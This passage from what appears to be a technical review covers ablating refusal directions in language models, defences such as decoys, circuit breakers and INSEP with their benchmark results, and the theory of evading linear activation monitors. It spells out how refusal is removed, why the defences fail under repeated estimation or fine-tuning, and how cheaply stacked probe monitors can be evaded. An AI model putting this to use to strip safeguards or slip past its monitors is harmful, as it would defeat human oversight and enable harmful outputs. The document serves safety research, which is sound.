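Jiang ran into this problem often. The small models had 128 coordinates per activation, and Jiang removed up to 100 directions. In all the bracket-counting models, probes still scored above chance after 100 removals. Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained models with 768 coordinates, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and removed up to 256 directions. Probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs on parity and bracket counting. On parity, probe accuracy after the removals averaged 54% in Pythia and 64% in Mamba (chance is 50%).

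The number of removals does not necessarily equal the number of dimensions that the concept occupies. Jin and colleagues note that the paper introducing iterative projection described protected attributes as spanning "dozens to hundreds" of directions, and that later researchers have used such counts to estimate a concept's dimension.

The example X = (S + N, N) shows why this inference fails. Iterative projection first removes (1, −1). A refitted probe still works, so the procedure also removes (1, 1), which leaves nothing, and the count is two. For the activation (S, N), the count would be one. The two activations contain the same information, since adding or subtracting the second coordinate turns one into the other. In both, the label depends on one variable, one direction is enough to read it, and removing one well-chosen direction is enough to hide it.

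Jin and colleagues prove that the count is two for activations of the form (S + aN, N) with any nonzero a, however small. The leftover signal shrinks as a approaches zero, so a real experiment with few samples might fail to detect it and stop at one. The count therefore depends on the coordinates, the type of probe, the amount of data and the stopping rule.

The count can be wrong by much more than one. In an eight-dimensional example, the concept had two dimensions, and removing two directions was enough to hide it. Iterative projection correctly counted two when the coordinates were only rotated. When Jin and colleagues also stretched the space so that the longest axis was at least three times the shortest, the count rose to eight in every trial. Measuring angles relative to the covariance of the data, as LEACE does, kept the count at two. However, Jin and colleagues do not regard covariance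 as the only correct way to measure angles, and a count obtained with it still describes a particular procedure.

Jin and colleagues found that stretching also changed the results for activations from a real video model, which they probed for whether a hand was touching an object. After ten removals, new probes averaged an AUROC of 0.665 with the original coordinates and 0.776 with stretched ones, although the images, the labels and the information in the activations were the same.

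A high count therefore doesn't show that a model has many backup copies of a concept. It also isn't directly connected to the number of refusal directions, which researchers measured by their effects on behaviour.

### Comparing with random subspaces

Removing many directions damages a model even if they are unrelated to the concept. The auditor therefore also removes random subspaces of the same dimension at the same place. If this does nearly as much damage, the damage from the original ablation is weak evidence about the concept.

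Jiang measured damage as a share of the accuracy that a model has above chance:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A model that fell from 98% to 64% on a task with a chance level of 50% would have a relative loss of 34/48, or 0.71. The results for the two pretrained models were:

| Task | Model | Loss from removing probe directions | Loss from removing random directions |
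|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Bracket counting | Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket counting | Mamba-130M | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On parity, the models clearly depended on the removed subspace, even though ablating a single direction had suggested that they hardly used it. The evidence is weaker on bracket counting, especially for Pythia, which lost 42% of its above-chance accuracy when random directions were removed. This loss is not surprising, because the 256 removed directions make up a third of the space.

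Removing fewer directions can give a fairer comparison between probe directions and random ones. In the small transformers trained to count brackets, removing 100 probe directions caused a relative loss of 0.93, while removing 100 random ones caused a loss of 0.59. With 32 directions, the losses were 0.83 and 0.04. An auditor should plot both losses against the number of directions removed instead of comparing them only after the final removal.

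These experiments support the method more than any particular conclusion about large language models. The two pretrained models are tiny by current standards, the tasks are artificial, and the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. Jiang did not test refusal or any other safety behaviour.

Random subspaces are also a weak control in one respect, because a random direction in d dimensions captures on average only 1/d of an activation's squared length. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) compared ablating concept directions with ablating random ones across 29 models and 17 concepts. He measured separation, the distance between the class means relative to the spread within the classes. Ablating the concept direction reduced separation in 472 of 493 cases. In those cases, the average reduction was 66.3%, compared with 0.07% for random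 directions. Henry warns against reading much into the ratio between these numbers, because doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio even if the model represents the concept in the same way.

A stricter control ablates random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the concept direction. Jiang ran this control for single directions and found relative losses of at most 0.004, so deleting variance does not by itself explain the damage from ablating the probe directions.

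Even a good random control can miss damage to related concepts. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of several language models in two ways, with LEACE and with an older method that removes the same number of dimensions but ignores correlations between coordinates. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the error in predicting text was 0.69 bits per byte both before any edit and after random removal. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with the older method, which is worse than the 2.90 from guessing tokens by their overall frequency. Both methods hid part of speech from linear probes, so much of the damage from the older one must have come from deleting other information. An auditor who had used only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

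### Measuring behaviour

The behaviour probably depends on the removed subspace if it stops after the ablation, refitted probes fail, and removing random subspaces does little harm. These results do not prove that the model performs the relevant computation there, because the removed subspace may only overlap with the one the model uses.

If refitted probes fail and the behaviour continues, the model must be getting the information in some other way. In one of Jiang's Mamba runs on parity, removing 23 directions left a new probe at 51.4% accuracy, practically chance, but the model solved the task as well as before. It may have used a nonlinear trace of the answer, or information stored at other tokens.

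If probes refitted after an ablation still work, a change in behaviour shows only that the model was sensitive to the edit. After Reblitz-Richardson ablated refusal in OLMo-3, for example, a probe for moral content still worked perfectly. Such an edit is enough for someone who wants the model to comply, but it would not support a developer's claim to have deleted dangerous knowledge, because further training might make that knowledge usable again.

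Belrose and colleagues saw a mild recovery of this kind. They used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of biographies and measured how much a profession classifier's accuracy differed between men and women. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, even though no linear probe could detect gender overall. This is possibly because LEACE equalised the mean representations of men and women across all professions together, which does not make them equal within each profession.

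### Zero ablation and mean ablation

The behavioural result also depends on the value that replaces the deleted component. The ablation formula used so far sets the component along r to zero. Mean ablation sets it to an average m instead, taken over some reference set of prompts:

h′ = h − (r·h)r + mr

Either way, every activation has the same component along r, so that component carries no information and refitted probes perform equally well. But later layers can respond very differently to the two values.

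Suppose a model refuses when the component along r exceeds 6.5, and that harmless requests have a component of 6 and harmful ones 8. Zero ablation sets every component to 0, so the model refuses nothing. Mean ablation over an equal mix of the two sets every component to 7, so the model refuses everything. Mean ablation over harmless requests alone sets every component to 6, so the model again refuses nothing. All three edits remove the same information, but the second has the opposite effect on behaviour from the other two.

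*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean ablation as different doses of the same intervention and measures how the effect of a direction changes with the dose. Zero ablation is a large dose if activations normally have a component far from zero along the direction, and it can push them outside the range that later layers received in training. LEACE avoids this because it leaves the overall mean of the activations unchanged. Auditors should state which value they used and, for mean ablation, which prompts they averaged over. If the result changes with that choice, the loss of information can't be the only cause.

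### Repair by later layers

An ablation can also look weaker than it is because other parts of the model compensate for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model as it recalled facts. When they ablated one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, another often made up for part of the loss. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), found the same kind of self-repair when they ablated individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. It occurred across ordinary text and in several models, but it was noisy and usually incomplete.

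Self-repair has several causes, and only some involve a backup. In a well-studied case, researchers ablated the heads that GPT-2 small uses to copy a name to the end of a sentence. A backup head took over some of the copying, while heads that normally suppress the name became less active. This loss of suppression can make an ablation's effect look small even when there is no backup. If a head adds 5 to a word's score and a later layer normally cancels 2 of that, ablating the head also removes the cancellation, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5.

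Normalisation has a similar effect. Transformers rescale activations to a standard size before each layer uses them, so deleting one component enlarges the others. For example, the activation (3, 4) has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 makes its second coordinate 0.8. Ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, 4), and rescaling then makes the second coordinate 1. Any contribution the second coordinate makes to the behaviour grows by a quarter, although no part of the model has changed what it does.

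Most of this research is on ablating heads and layers, so it is only indirect evidence about directions. Prakash and colleagues found backup features for refusal, which suggests that something similar happens with directions. Henry's results also fit the idea that later layers rebuild an ablated concept. In three models, he compared ablations at different depths for concepts that had several suitable sites. Ablating at the deepest site reduced the final separation (the distance between class means) most in 40 of 42 cases, perhaps because it left the fewest layers to restore the concept. In GPT-2, ablation increased the final separation for 12 of 17 concepts. Henry did not refit probes or test behaviour, so these distances can't show how much usable information returned.

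An auditor can check whether later layers rebuild an ablated concept by refitting probes at those layers as well as at the ablated one. If the probes can't detect the concept right after the ablation but can detect it at a later layer, the ablation was incomplete. Later layers compute everything from the residual stream, so they could not rebuild the concept if the edit had removed all trace of it at every token. The information must have survived in a nonlinear form or at a token that the edit missed.

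Ablating at several layers can prevent rebuilding, but an edit in an early layer changes the activations that reach the later ones. The concept may then lie along a different direction from the one estimated on the original model. This could explain why ablating at all of a concept's sites worked better than ablating at the best single site for 13 of 16 concepts in Henry's Qwen model but for none of the 26 in the other two models. To deal with this problem, Belrose and colleagues fit an eraser at the first layer, apply it, run the edited activations through to the next layer, and fit the next eraser on the result, continuing through the model in order.

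## Training models whose refusal is harder to remove

A developer who releases a model's weights can't stop anyone from ablating a direction in it. The developer can only prepare the model so that ablation removes less of its refusal, or damages the model so much that its answers are of little use. Several research groups have built such defences since 2024. Most work well in at least some models when an attacker ablates one estimated direction, but much less well when the attacker keeps estimating new directions on the defended model.

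### Hiding a direction or removing dependence on it

Some defences leave refusal dependent on one direction but make that direction hard to estimate. Others try to train the model to refuse without it. However well a developer hides the direction, ablating it still ends refusal in a model with a single refusal score, as in example A, but no single direction has this effect in a model with two detectors, as in example B.

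Ablating one estimated direction can't distinguish these cases, because the model still refuses in both. A better test is to estimate directions again on the defended model, using other prompts and methods, and remove several of them. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem in image classifiers, where training had made the gradient a poor guide for attackers without making the model secure.

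The simplest ways of hiding a direction fail once someone re-estimates it. If an edit multiplies every activation by a fixed matrix M, the difference between the class means changes from μ₁ − μ₂ to M(μ₁ − μ₂), and anyone who recomputes the means finds the new direction. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested several such edits on Llama 3 8B. Ablation still succeeded on 68% of harmful requests after the refusal direction was rotated, and on 92% after a linear edit mixed other directions into it.

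### Longer refusals

Chat models usually refuse in a short, standard sentence. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suggest that this habit concentrates refusal in one direction. "Abliteration" is a common name for ablating that direction. They trained three small models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain why. The training data contained 4,289 such refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers.

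After ablation, the original models refused only 14% to 21% of harmful questions, while the retrained ones refused 91% to 97%. The retraining itself lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Ablation damaged the retrained models more than the originals. It lowered the retrained Llama 2 7B's MMLU score from 46.4 to 41.8 and made about 11% of its answers incoherent, whereas the original model lost less than a point and stayed coherent. This is partly an advantage for the developer, because an attacker ends up with a worse model.

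It is less clear that refusal had spread over more directions, because Abu Shairah and colleagues estimated new directions on each retrained model but ablated only one at a time. They also mainly compared the retrained models with the original models, not with models trained to give short refusals to the same questions, so some of the benefit may come from the extra safety training. They did not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

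### Training while the direction is ablated

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, started from the finding that text attacks weaken the refusal direction. They applied four such attacks to three models and then restored the component along that direction to its normal value for harmful requests. Most of the attacks stopped working. Ablation could therefore substitute for adversarial prompts, and it takes much less computation than finding them.

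ReFAT, a method from Yu and colleagues, trains a model to refuse harmful requests while it ablates a difference-in-means direction. It computes this direction from small random samples of harmful and harmless prompts, and recomputes it regularly because training changes it. Yu and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces the component along the direction with its average over harmless prompts, because setting the component to zero had noticeably harmed the model in early experiments.

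Muhamed and colleagues later tested a publicly released Llama 3 8B trained this way. Ablation succeeded on 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. But the defended model fully answered 60.4% of harmless XSTest requests, down from 94.8%. An automated search for effective weight edits still succeeded on 85.3% of harmful requests, compared with 88.7% without the defence. When they trained five other models with the same method, the success rate of ordinary ablation ranged from 0% to 57.6%.

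In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) proposed a similar method called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It adds an ablation-based objective to training and can be combined with other defences. In their tests it reduced the success of ablation by only 10% to 20%.

### Redirecting harmful activations

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024. The training pushes a model's activations on harmful requests towards unrelated or random targets, while keeping activations on harmless requests close to their original values. This is meant to disrupt the processing that leads to a harmful answer, whether or not the model refuses.

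In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, ablation succeeded on only 1.1% of harmful requests in a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers. However, the same model answered 11.3% of harmful requests without an attack, compared with 3.8% for the undefended model. The difference was larger in Yi 1.5 9B, which answered 0% after ablation and 50.3% without it. An attacker would therefore have obtained more harmful answers from these models without ablation. In the Llama model, ablation also lowered answer quality from 7.7 to 5.4 on MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, so the low success rate after ablation probably reflects poor text as well as refusal.

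The defence also failed to transfer to some models. Ablation succeeded on 77.6% of requests in Qwen3 8B and 65.0% in Gemma 2 9B, close to or not far below the rates without circuit breakers. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the multi-direction attack of Piras and colleagues broke circuit breakers that had withstood single-direction ablation.

### Planting a decoy

Decoy Direction Optimization leaves the refusal mechanism alone and adds a larger, irrelevant difference between harmful and harmless requests. Muhamed and colleagues repurpose a few neurons that contribute little to the model. Each neuron reads the activation's component a along the refusal direction and writes an output along a perpendicular decoy direction. The size of the output is proportional to

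a²σ(βa)

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and β controls how sharply. Harmful requests have a large positive a and produce a strong decoy, while requests with a negative a produce very little.

Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ by 1 on average along the refusal direction and by 10 along the decoy. The difference-in-means direction is then (1, 10)/√101, which has a cosine of 0.10 with the refusal direction. If a later layer writes a refusal signal of 1 and no decoy signal, ablating the difference-in-means direction removes about 1% of the refusal signal.

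Muhamed and colleagues prove a general limit on this overlap. If the decoy contributes a difference of length D, and everything else contributes a difference of length ρ, of which ρᵣ lies along refusal, then

cosine ≤ ρᵣ / (D − ρ)

The limit in the example is 1/(10 − 1), or about 0.11. It applies to a single estimate, so it doesn't cover an attacker who ablates the decoy and then estimates again.

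Several decoys can protect against an attacker who removes several directions at once, but each has to be weaker. If the sum of their squared strengths is fixed, each of k equal decoys has 1/√k the strength of a single one. In Llama 3 8B, using four differently triggered decoys instead of one raised the attack success rate from 10% to 27% when one direction was removed, but lowered it from 5% to 2% when 16 were removed.

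With its standard settings, the method reduced the success rate of ablation in Llama 3 8B from 85.1% to 1.8%. The MMLU score fell from 68.1 to 66.8, and the share of harmless XSTest requests fully answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%. A further edit that removed a direction for mistaken refusals raised this share to 99.2%. The automated search succeeded on 18.0% of harmful requests. Ablation succeeded on less than 10% of requests in all six model families tested. Each run took about two minutes on one GPU, although finding good settings for a model takes several runs.

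*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) describes another defence that also misleads the attacker's estimate. The defence maps refusal activations to random substitutes, or aliases, and edits later parts of the model so that they can still read the aliases.

### Making harmful and harmless activations overlap

INSEP removes the difference from which an attacker estimates the direction. Brugere and colleagues measure how well harmful and harmless activations separate along the difference-in-means direction:

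d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the means of the two classes' components along the direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. If the means are 8 and 6 and both variances are 0.25, d is 8. Raising both variances to 4 lowers d to 0.5, even though the means stay the same.

Training lowers d while keeping the original model's refusals and ordinary answers. At each step, the method recomputes the direction and selects the prompts that are still easiest to separate. It also trains the model to refuse even when its answer already begins with words of agreement.

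The overlap is limited to one direction. In Llama 3.2 1B, INSEP reduced the AUROC along the difference-in-means direction from 0.997 to 0.488, about chance, but a linear classifier fitted to the defended model still reached 0.999. The model therefore fails the refit check, and a monitor could still use the information.

Brugere and colleagues then ablated that classifier's direction and scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. In the undefended model, ablating the classifier's direction gave a score of 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the difference-in-means direction. In the defended model, the scores were 0.036 and 0.032. The direction that best separated the classes was therefore not the one that controlled refusal. It already separated them at the first layer of the undefended model, so it probably reflects the content of the request.

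This is better evidence than a test with only the usual direction, but it doesn't rule out that refusal still depends on a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found directions in ordinary models by optimising for their effect on the model. An attack using a direction optimised in the same way on the defended model might still remove refusal, but Brugere and colleagues did not test one.

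### The INSEP benchmark

Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. The defences were INSEP, ReFAT, ART, refusal aliases, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning. The comparison did not include two other defences, longer refusals and decoys. The attacks were difference-in-means ablation, affine concept editing, self-organising-map ablation, an automated search and prefilling.

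Their composite score guards against models that seem safe only because they no longer work:

composite = (1 − harm) × Q × K

Q is the lowest of three rates: coherent answers, direct answers, and harmless requests not refused. K is the share of the original MMLU score that the model keeps, capped at 1. The worst-attack score uses the harm from the attack that works best on each model.

| Defence | Average harm | Harmless requests refused | Change in MMLU (points) | Composite | Worst-attack composite |
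|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.499 | 6.1% | – | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| INSEP | 0.083 | 10.5% | −1.3 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 11.4% | −0.5 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 8.0% | −1.1 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 24.0% | −4.2 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 9.4% | −5.7 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 5.0% | 0.0 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Refusal aliases (seven models) | 0.162 | 24.9% | −11.2 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

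The figures above are averages across models, which hide some large failures. Latent adversarial training reduced harm in Llama 3.2 1B to 0.003, but the model also refused about 87% of harmless requests. With ART, the same model often gave vague non-answers, such as saying that it didn't understand the question. INSEP raised the refusal of harmless requests from 10% to 22% in Phi-4, and in Mistral 7B harm remained between 0.23 and 0.37 under every attack.

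INSEP's lead is large, but the test conditions favoured it in some ways. Its developers ran the benchmark, the attackers' prompts came largely from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts, and INSEP was trained against prefilling. However, leaving prefilling out lowered INSEP's composite only from 0.799 to 0.789. Estimating the direction from a separate prompt collection did not help the attacker either, at least in Llama 3.2 1B.

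The settings of the other defences mattered more. The main results use default settings, but when Brugere and colleagues tried 100 configurations of several defences on Qwen2.5 7B, the best composite score rose from 0.459 to 0.763 for circuit breakers and from 0.416 to 0.743 for *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*. INSEP scored 0.864 with its default settings. Each improved score comes from a single training run.

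Poor implementation may also explain some of ReFAT's results. Brugere and colleagues rebuilt the method from the paper and found more harm than with no defence, whereas Muhamed and colleagues found that the released Llama model resisted ordinary ablation well. The two studies also used different models, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Attackers can also estimate the direction at tokens that INSEP was not trained to protect. In Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who could choose among the last five tokens reached a worst-case harm of 0.328, compared with 0.795 in the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five tokens lowered this to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps.

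### Estimating the direction again

Muhamed and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether defences hide refusal or remove its dependence on a few directions. They estimated new directions on the defended Llama 3 8B models, ablated them, and repeated this for eight rounds, keeping earlier ablations in place. The table includes RepBend, a trained defence that also reshapes activations on harmful requests. The decoy model uses eight groups of neurons, each with a different trigger.

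| Defence | Attack success in round 1 | Highest success (round) | MT-Bench before attack | MT-Bench in that round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% (1) | 7.89 | 7.47 |
| RepBend | 4% | 58% (7) | 7.69 | 6.62 |
| ReFAT | 3% | 60% (7) | 7.37 | 3.46 |
| Decoys | 0% | 65% (5) | 7.67 | 6.17 |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 75% (3) | 7.73 | 7.11 |

After a single round of the attack, all four defences seemed to have nearly solved the problem. After several rounds, the attack succeeded on most requests in every model, and Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that repeated estimation remains a challenge for every defence they tested. The defences still made the attack harder. Reaching the highest success rate took more rounds and reduced the quality of the model's answers by 1.5 points with decoys but only 0.6 points with circuit breakers, compared with 0.4 points without a defence.

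The decoy result fits a defence that hides refusal, since the original mechanism remains after the attacker removes the decoys. The ReFAT result is harder to interpret. The attack success rate against it stayed below 10% for six rounds, which might mean that refusal no longer depended on a few directions. But the model's MT-Bench score had already fallen to 2.46 in the first round, so it may have been unable to write useful harmful answers.

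The number of rounds doesn't measure how many dimensions refusal has. In the undefended model, the attack's success rate fell from 73% in the first round to 34% in the fourth and later rose to 69%, so removing more directions sometimes made the attack less effective.

INSEP and longer refusals have not undergone this test. In the INSEP benchmark, the strongest attack on INSEP in four of the eight models was self-organising-map ablation, which removes several directions. Its average harm was still only 0.113. This is encouraging, but the attack's directions were not optimised against the defended model.

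### Fine-tuning and text attacks

An attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which doesn't require finding a refusal direction. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned the defended versions of Llama 3.2 1B on harmful examples for 100 steps. Harm rose to between 0.705 and 0.790 for all seven defences, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. INSEP, which had kept harm to at most 0.146 under the other attacks, reached 0.717.

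Defences against fine-tuning don't solve the problem either. Kuo and colleagues ablated refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B models, each protected by one of two such defences. TAR trains a model to keep refusing after simulated fine-tuning attacks, while SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. On one set of harmful requests, ablation raised the success rate from 5% to 26% with TAR and from 2% to 73% with SEAM, compared with 85% after ablation in the undefended model. These rates count a request as answered if any of many variations of the attack worked, but in both SEAM and TAR models, ten variations chosen in advance recovered about 85% of the full effect on average.

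Text attacks also remain a problem. Muhamed and colleagues tested PAIR, an automated text attack, on Llama 3 8B. It succeeded on 55.1% of requests against the undefended model and on 30.0% to 43.6% against the defended versions. Against the version defended with decoys, PAIR succeeded on 37.5% of requests, while ordinary ablation succeeded on only 1.8%.

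## What research on evading classifiers implies for monitors

Users of a hosted model can try to word a harmful request so that the model's monitor misses it. Security researchers have studied this kind of evasion since 2004, first with spam filters and later with image classifiers. Their results suggest that adding directions to a monitor makes evasion harder, but often only slightly. However, these results assume that attackers can change whatever the classifier reads and, in many cases, that they can see its decisions. Attackers can't always do these things with a hosted language model.

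### Spam filters

Developers usually train a classifier as if the data will stay the same after deployment. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that spammers change their messages once a filter starts catching them, and treated filtering as a game between spammer and defender. In this game, according to the review *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), the defender trains a filter on untouched data, the spammer finds the best changes for getting past it, and the defender trains a new filter that responds best to those changes. In the spam experiments, a filter built this way did much better than one trained in the usual way.

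Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek thought this unrealistic. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), they studied an attacker who can only submit messages and see which ones the filter flags. Each message is scored by how much worse it is for the attacker than his ideal message. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest score among the messages that the filter lets through.

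Lowd and Meek proved two results about evading linear classifiers, which flag a message x if w·x exceeds a threshold. If the features are continuous and the total change to a message is a weighted sum of the changes to its features, an attacker can evade the classifier with a total change as close to the minimum as they like. The number of queries this takes grows only polynomially with the number of features. If the features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a word appears, and every change counts equally, the attacker can always evade the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

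The attacker can do this without working out the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek showed that, with yes-or-no features, even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Evading a classifier can therefore be much easier than reconstructing it, and keeping a monitor's weights secret gives limited protection.

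They also tested the theory on two common kinds of linear filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters were strict and flagged 10% of legitimate email. Lowd and Meek simulated 1,000 attacks for each combination of filter and word list:

| Words the attacker could change | Filter | Median number of changes | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median number of queries |
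|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

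Among attacks that found at least one feature affecting the decision, none needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes, although the theorem allows twice the minimum. The table leaves out attacks that found no such feature, which happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek think a real spammer could usually have started again from a different pair of messages.

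A linear probe is the same kind of classifier, but its inputs are activations instead of word counts. The theorem for continuous features would apply to it directly if an attacker could submit any activation.

### The cost of evading several linear monitors

Suppose for now that the attacker can change an activation h directly, and that the cost is the length of the change. The margin m of a linear monitor is the amount by which a harmful activation's score, w·h + b, exceeds the threshold of zero. A change d alters the score by w·d, which can lower it by at most ‖w‖‖d‖. The attacker therefore needs a change of length at least

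m / ‖w‖

and a change pointing directly against w achieves this. The earlier example had a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = −1, which gave the activation (2, 1, 5) a score of 1. The weights have length one, so a change of length 1 is enough. Subtracting them gives (1.4, 0.2, 5), which scores exactly zero. Doubling w and b would double the score but leave this distance the same, so a high raw score does not make a monitor hard to evade.

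Now suppose that there are k monitors with orthogonal unit directions r₁, …, rₖ and margins m₁, …, mₖ, and that an alarm sounds if any one of them fires. The attacker has to lower the component along each direction rᵢ by at least mᵢ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the change is at least the sum of the squares of these components:

‖d‖² ≥ (r₁·d)² + … + (rₖ·d)² ≥ m₁² + … + mₖ²

The attacker can reach this limit by subtracting mᵢrᵢ for every i. Evading two monitors with margins of 3 and 4 therefore takes a change of length 5, not 7. If all k margins equal m, the required length is m√k, so evading 16 monitors takes a change only four times as large as evading one, and 100 monitors are needed to make it ten times as large. The square root arises for the same reason as the 1/α² limit on the number of refusal directions, because one diagonal step moves along every axis at once.

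This is the best case for directions that don't conflict with one another. Suppose instead that every pair has the same non-negative cosine c. The cheapest change points against the sum of the directions, and its length is

m √( k / (1 + (k − 1)c) )

With c = 0.5, evading 16 monitors takes a change 1.37 times as large as evading one. Adding more monitors never raises this ratio above 1.41. Shah and colleagues' 55 harm probes were more alike than these monitors. If the probes had equal margins and cosines of 0.95 with one another, evading all 55 would take a change less than 3% larger than evading one. Monitors whose directions have negative cosines are harder to evade together, because lowering one score raises another. Evading two monitors with a cosine of −0.5 takes a change twice as large as evading one.

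These figures are for fixed thresholds. Adding monitors causes more false alarms, and a developer who raises the thresholds to compensate shrinks every margin. The gain from 16 orthogonal monitors would then be less than fourfold.

If an alarm sounds only when all the monitors fire, rather than when any one does, the attacker has to evade only the easiest one. With margins of 3 and 4, this reduces the smallest change needed from 5 to 3.

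How much harder it is to evade several monitors than one also depends on how the attacker's effort is measured. Suppose each of 16 monitors reads its own coordinate, and evading each requires the same size of change. Evading all 16 takes 16 times as much effort as evading one if effort is the sum of the changes to the coordinates, but no more effort if it is the largest change to any coordinate. A claim that extra directions make a monitor several times more robust is therefore meaningless unless it specifies how effort is measured.

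### Convex regions

Adding linear probes to a monitor also leaves it within a class of classifiers that attackers can search efficiently. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Suppose that h and h′ both pass every probe, so that all their scores are at most zero. For any t between 0 and 1, the score of the mixture th + (1 − t)h′ on probe i is

t(wᵢ·h + bᵢ) + (1 − t)(wᵢ·h′ + bᵢ) ≤ 0

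The mixture therefore passes too, and the unflagged region is convex however many probes there are.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended Lowd and Meek's results to every classifier whose flagged or unflagged region is convex. These include single linear classifiers, combinations like the one above, and two common kinds of anomaly detector. One flags anything outside a hypersphere around normal examples. The other uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the subspace in which normal examples vary most, and flags anything too far from it.

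Their results depend on which region is convex and on how the attacker measures cost:

| Convex region | Example of a monitor | Weighted sum of changes | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | Alarm if any linear probe fires, or if an activation is too far from normal ones | Polynomial number of queries | Polynomial number of queries |
| Flagged | Alarm only if all linear probes fire, or if an activation is close to a known harmful one | Polynomial number of queries | Exponential number of queries in the worst case |

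When the unflagged region is convex, the result holds for the Euclidean length used in the m√k calculation and for many other convex measures of the size of a change. The exponential bound therefore does not protect a developer who adds probes and raises an alarm whenever any one of them fires.

The other kind of monitor, which raises an alarm only when every probe fires, can be evaded with a small change, as the example with margins of 3 and 4 showed. That is consistent with the bound, which concerns how hard it is to find a change close to the smallest one that works, not how large that change is. In 5,120 dimensions, an attacker would need more than 10³¹⁹ queries in the worst case to guarantee finding a change at most twice the smallest size. But the worst case covers every possible convex region, including very complicated ones, and a region with a few flat sides is much simpler.

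The theorem shows that adding linear probes cannot make evasion exponentially hard, but a polynomial number of queries can still be impractical. When changes are measured by Euclidean length and the unflagged region is convex, the number of queries in Nelson and colleagues' method grows roughly as the fifth power of the dimension. For 5,120 dimensions, that power is about 3.5 × 10¹⁸. Attackers need far fewer queries in simpler cases. For example, when there is a single linear boundary and changes are measured by a weighted sum, the number grows roughly in proportion to the dimension.

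When several probes leave a convex region unflagged, a single linear probe can be as hard to evade as the whole set for any one harmful activation outside that region. In the example with margins of 3 and 4, if the corner of the unflagged region is at (0, 0), the harmful activation is at (3, 4). A probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of zero gives this activation a score of 5, so evading the probe requires moving the activation a distance of at least 5, the same as evading both original monitors. The probe flags nothing that the original pair would have passed, so it causes no new false alarms.

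But the single probe misses other activations, such as (3, −4), which it scores at −1.4 and which the first of the two original monitors would have caught. Several linear probes therefore help mainly by covering different kinds of harmful request, as in example B, where one detector responded to each kind. For any one request, a well-chosen single probe can be just as hard to evade as several.

Nelson and colleagues' theorem no longer applies if a developer uses a small neural network as the probe, or a rule such as "A and B both fire, or C fires", but this does not make the monitor secure. Using many dimensions does not guarantee security either. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that attackers have evaded detectors that measure distance from normal activations across thousands of dimensions.

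### Detectors that failed adaptive tests

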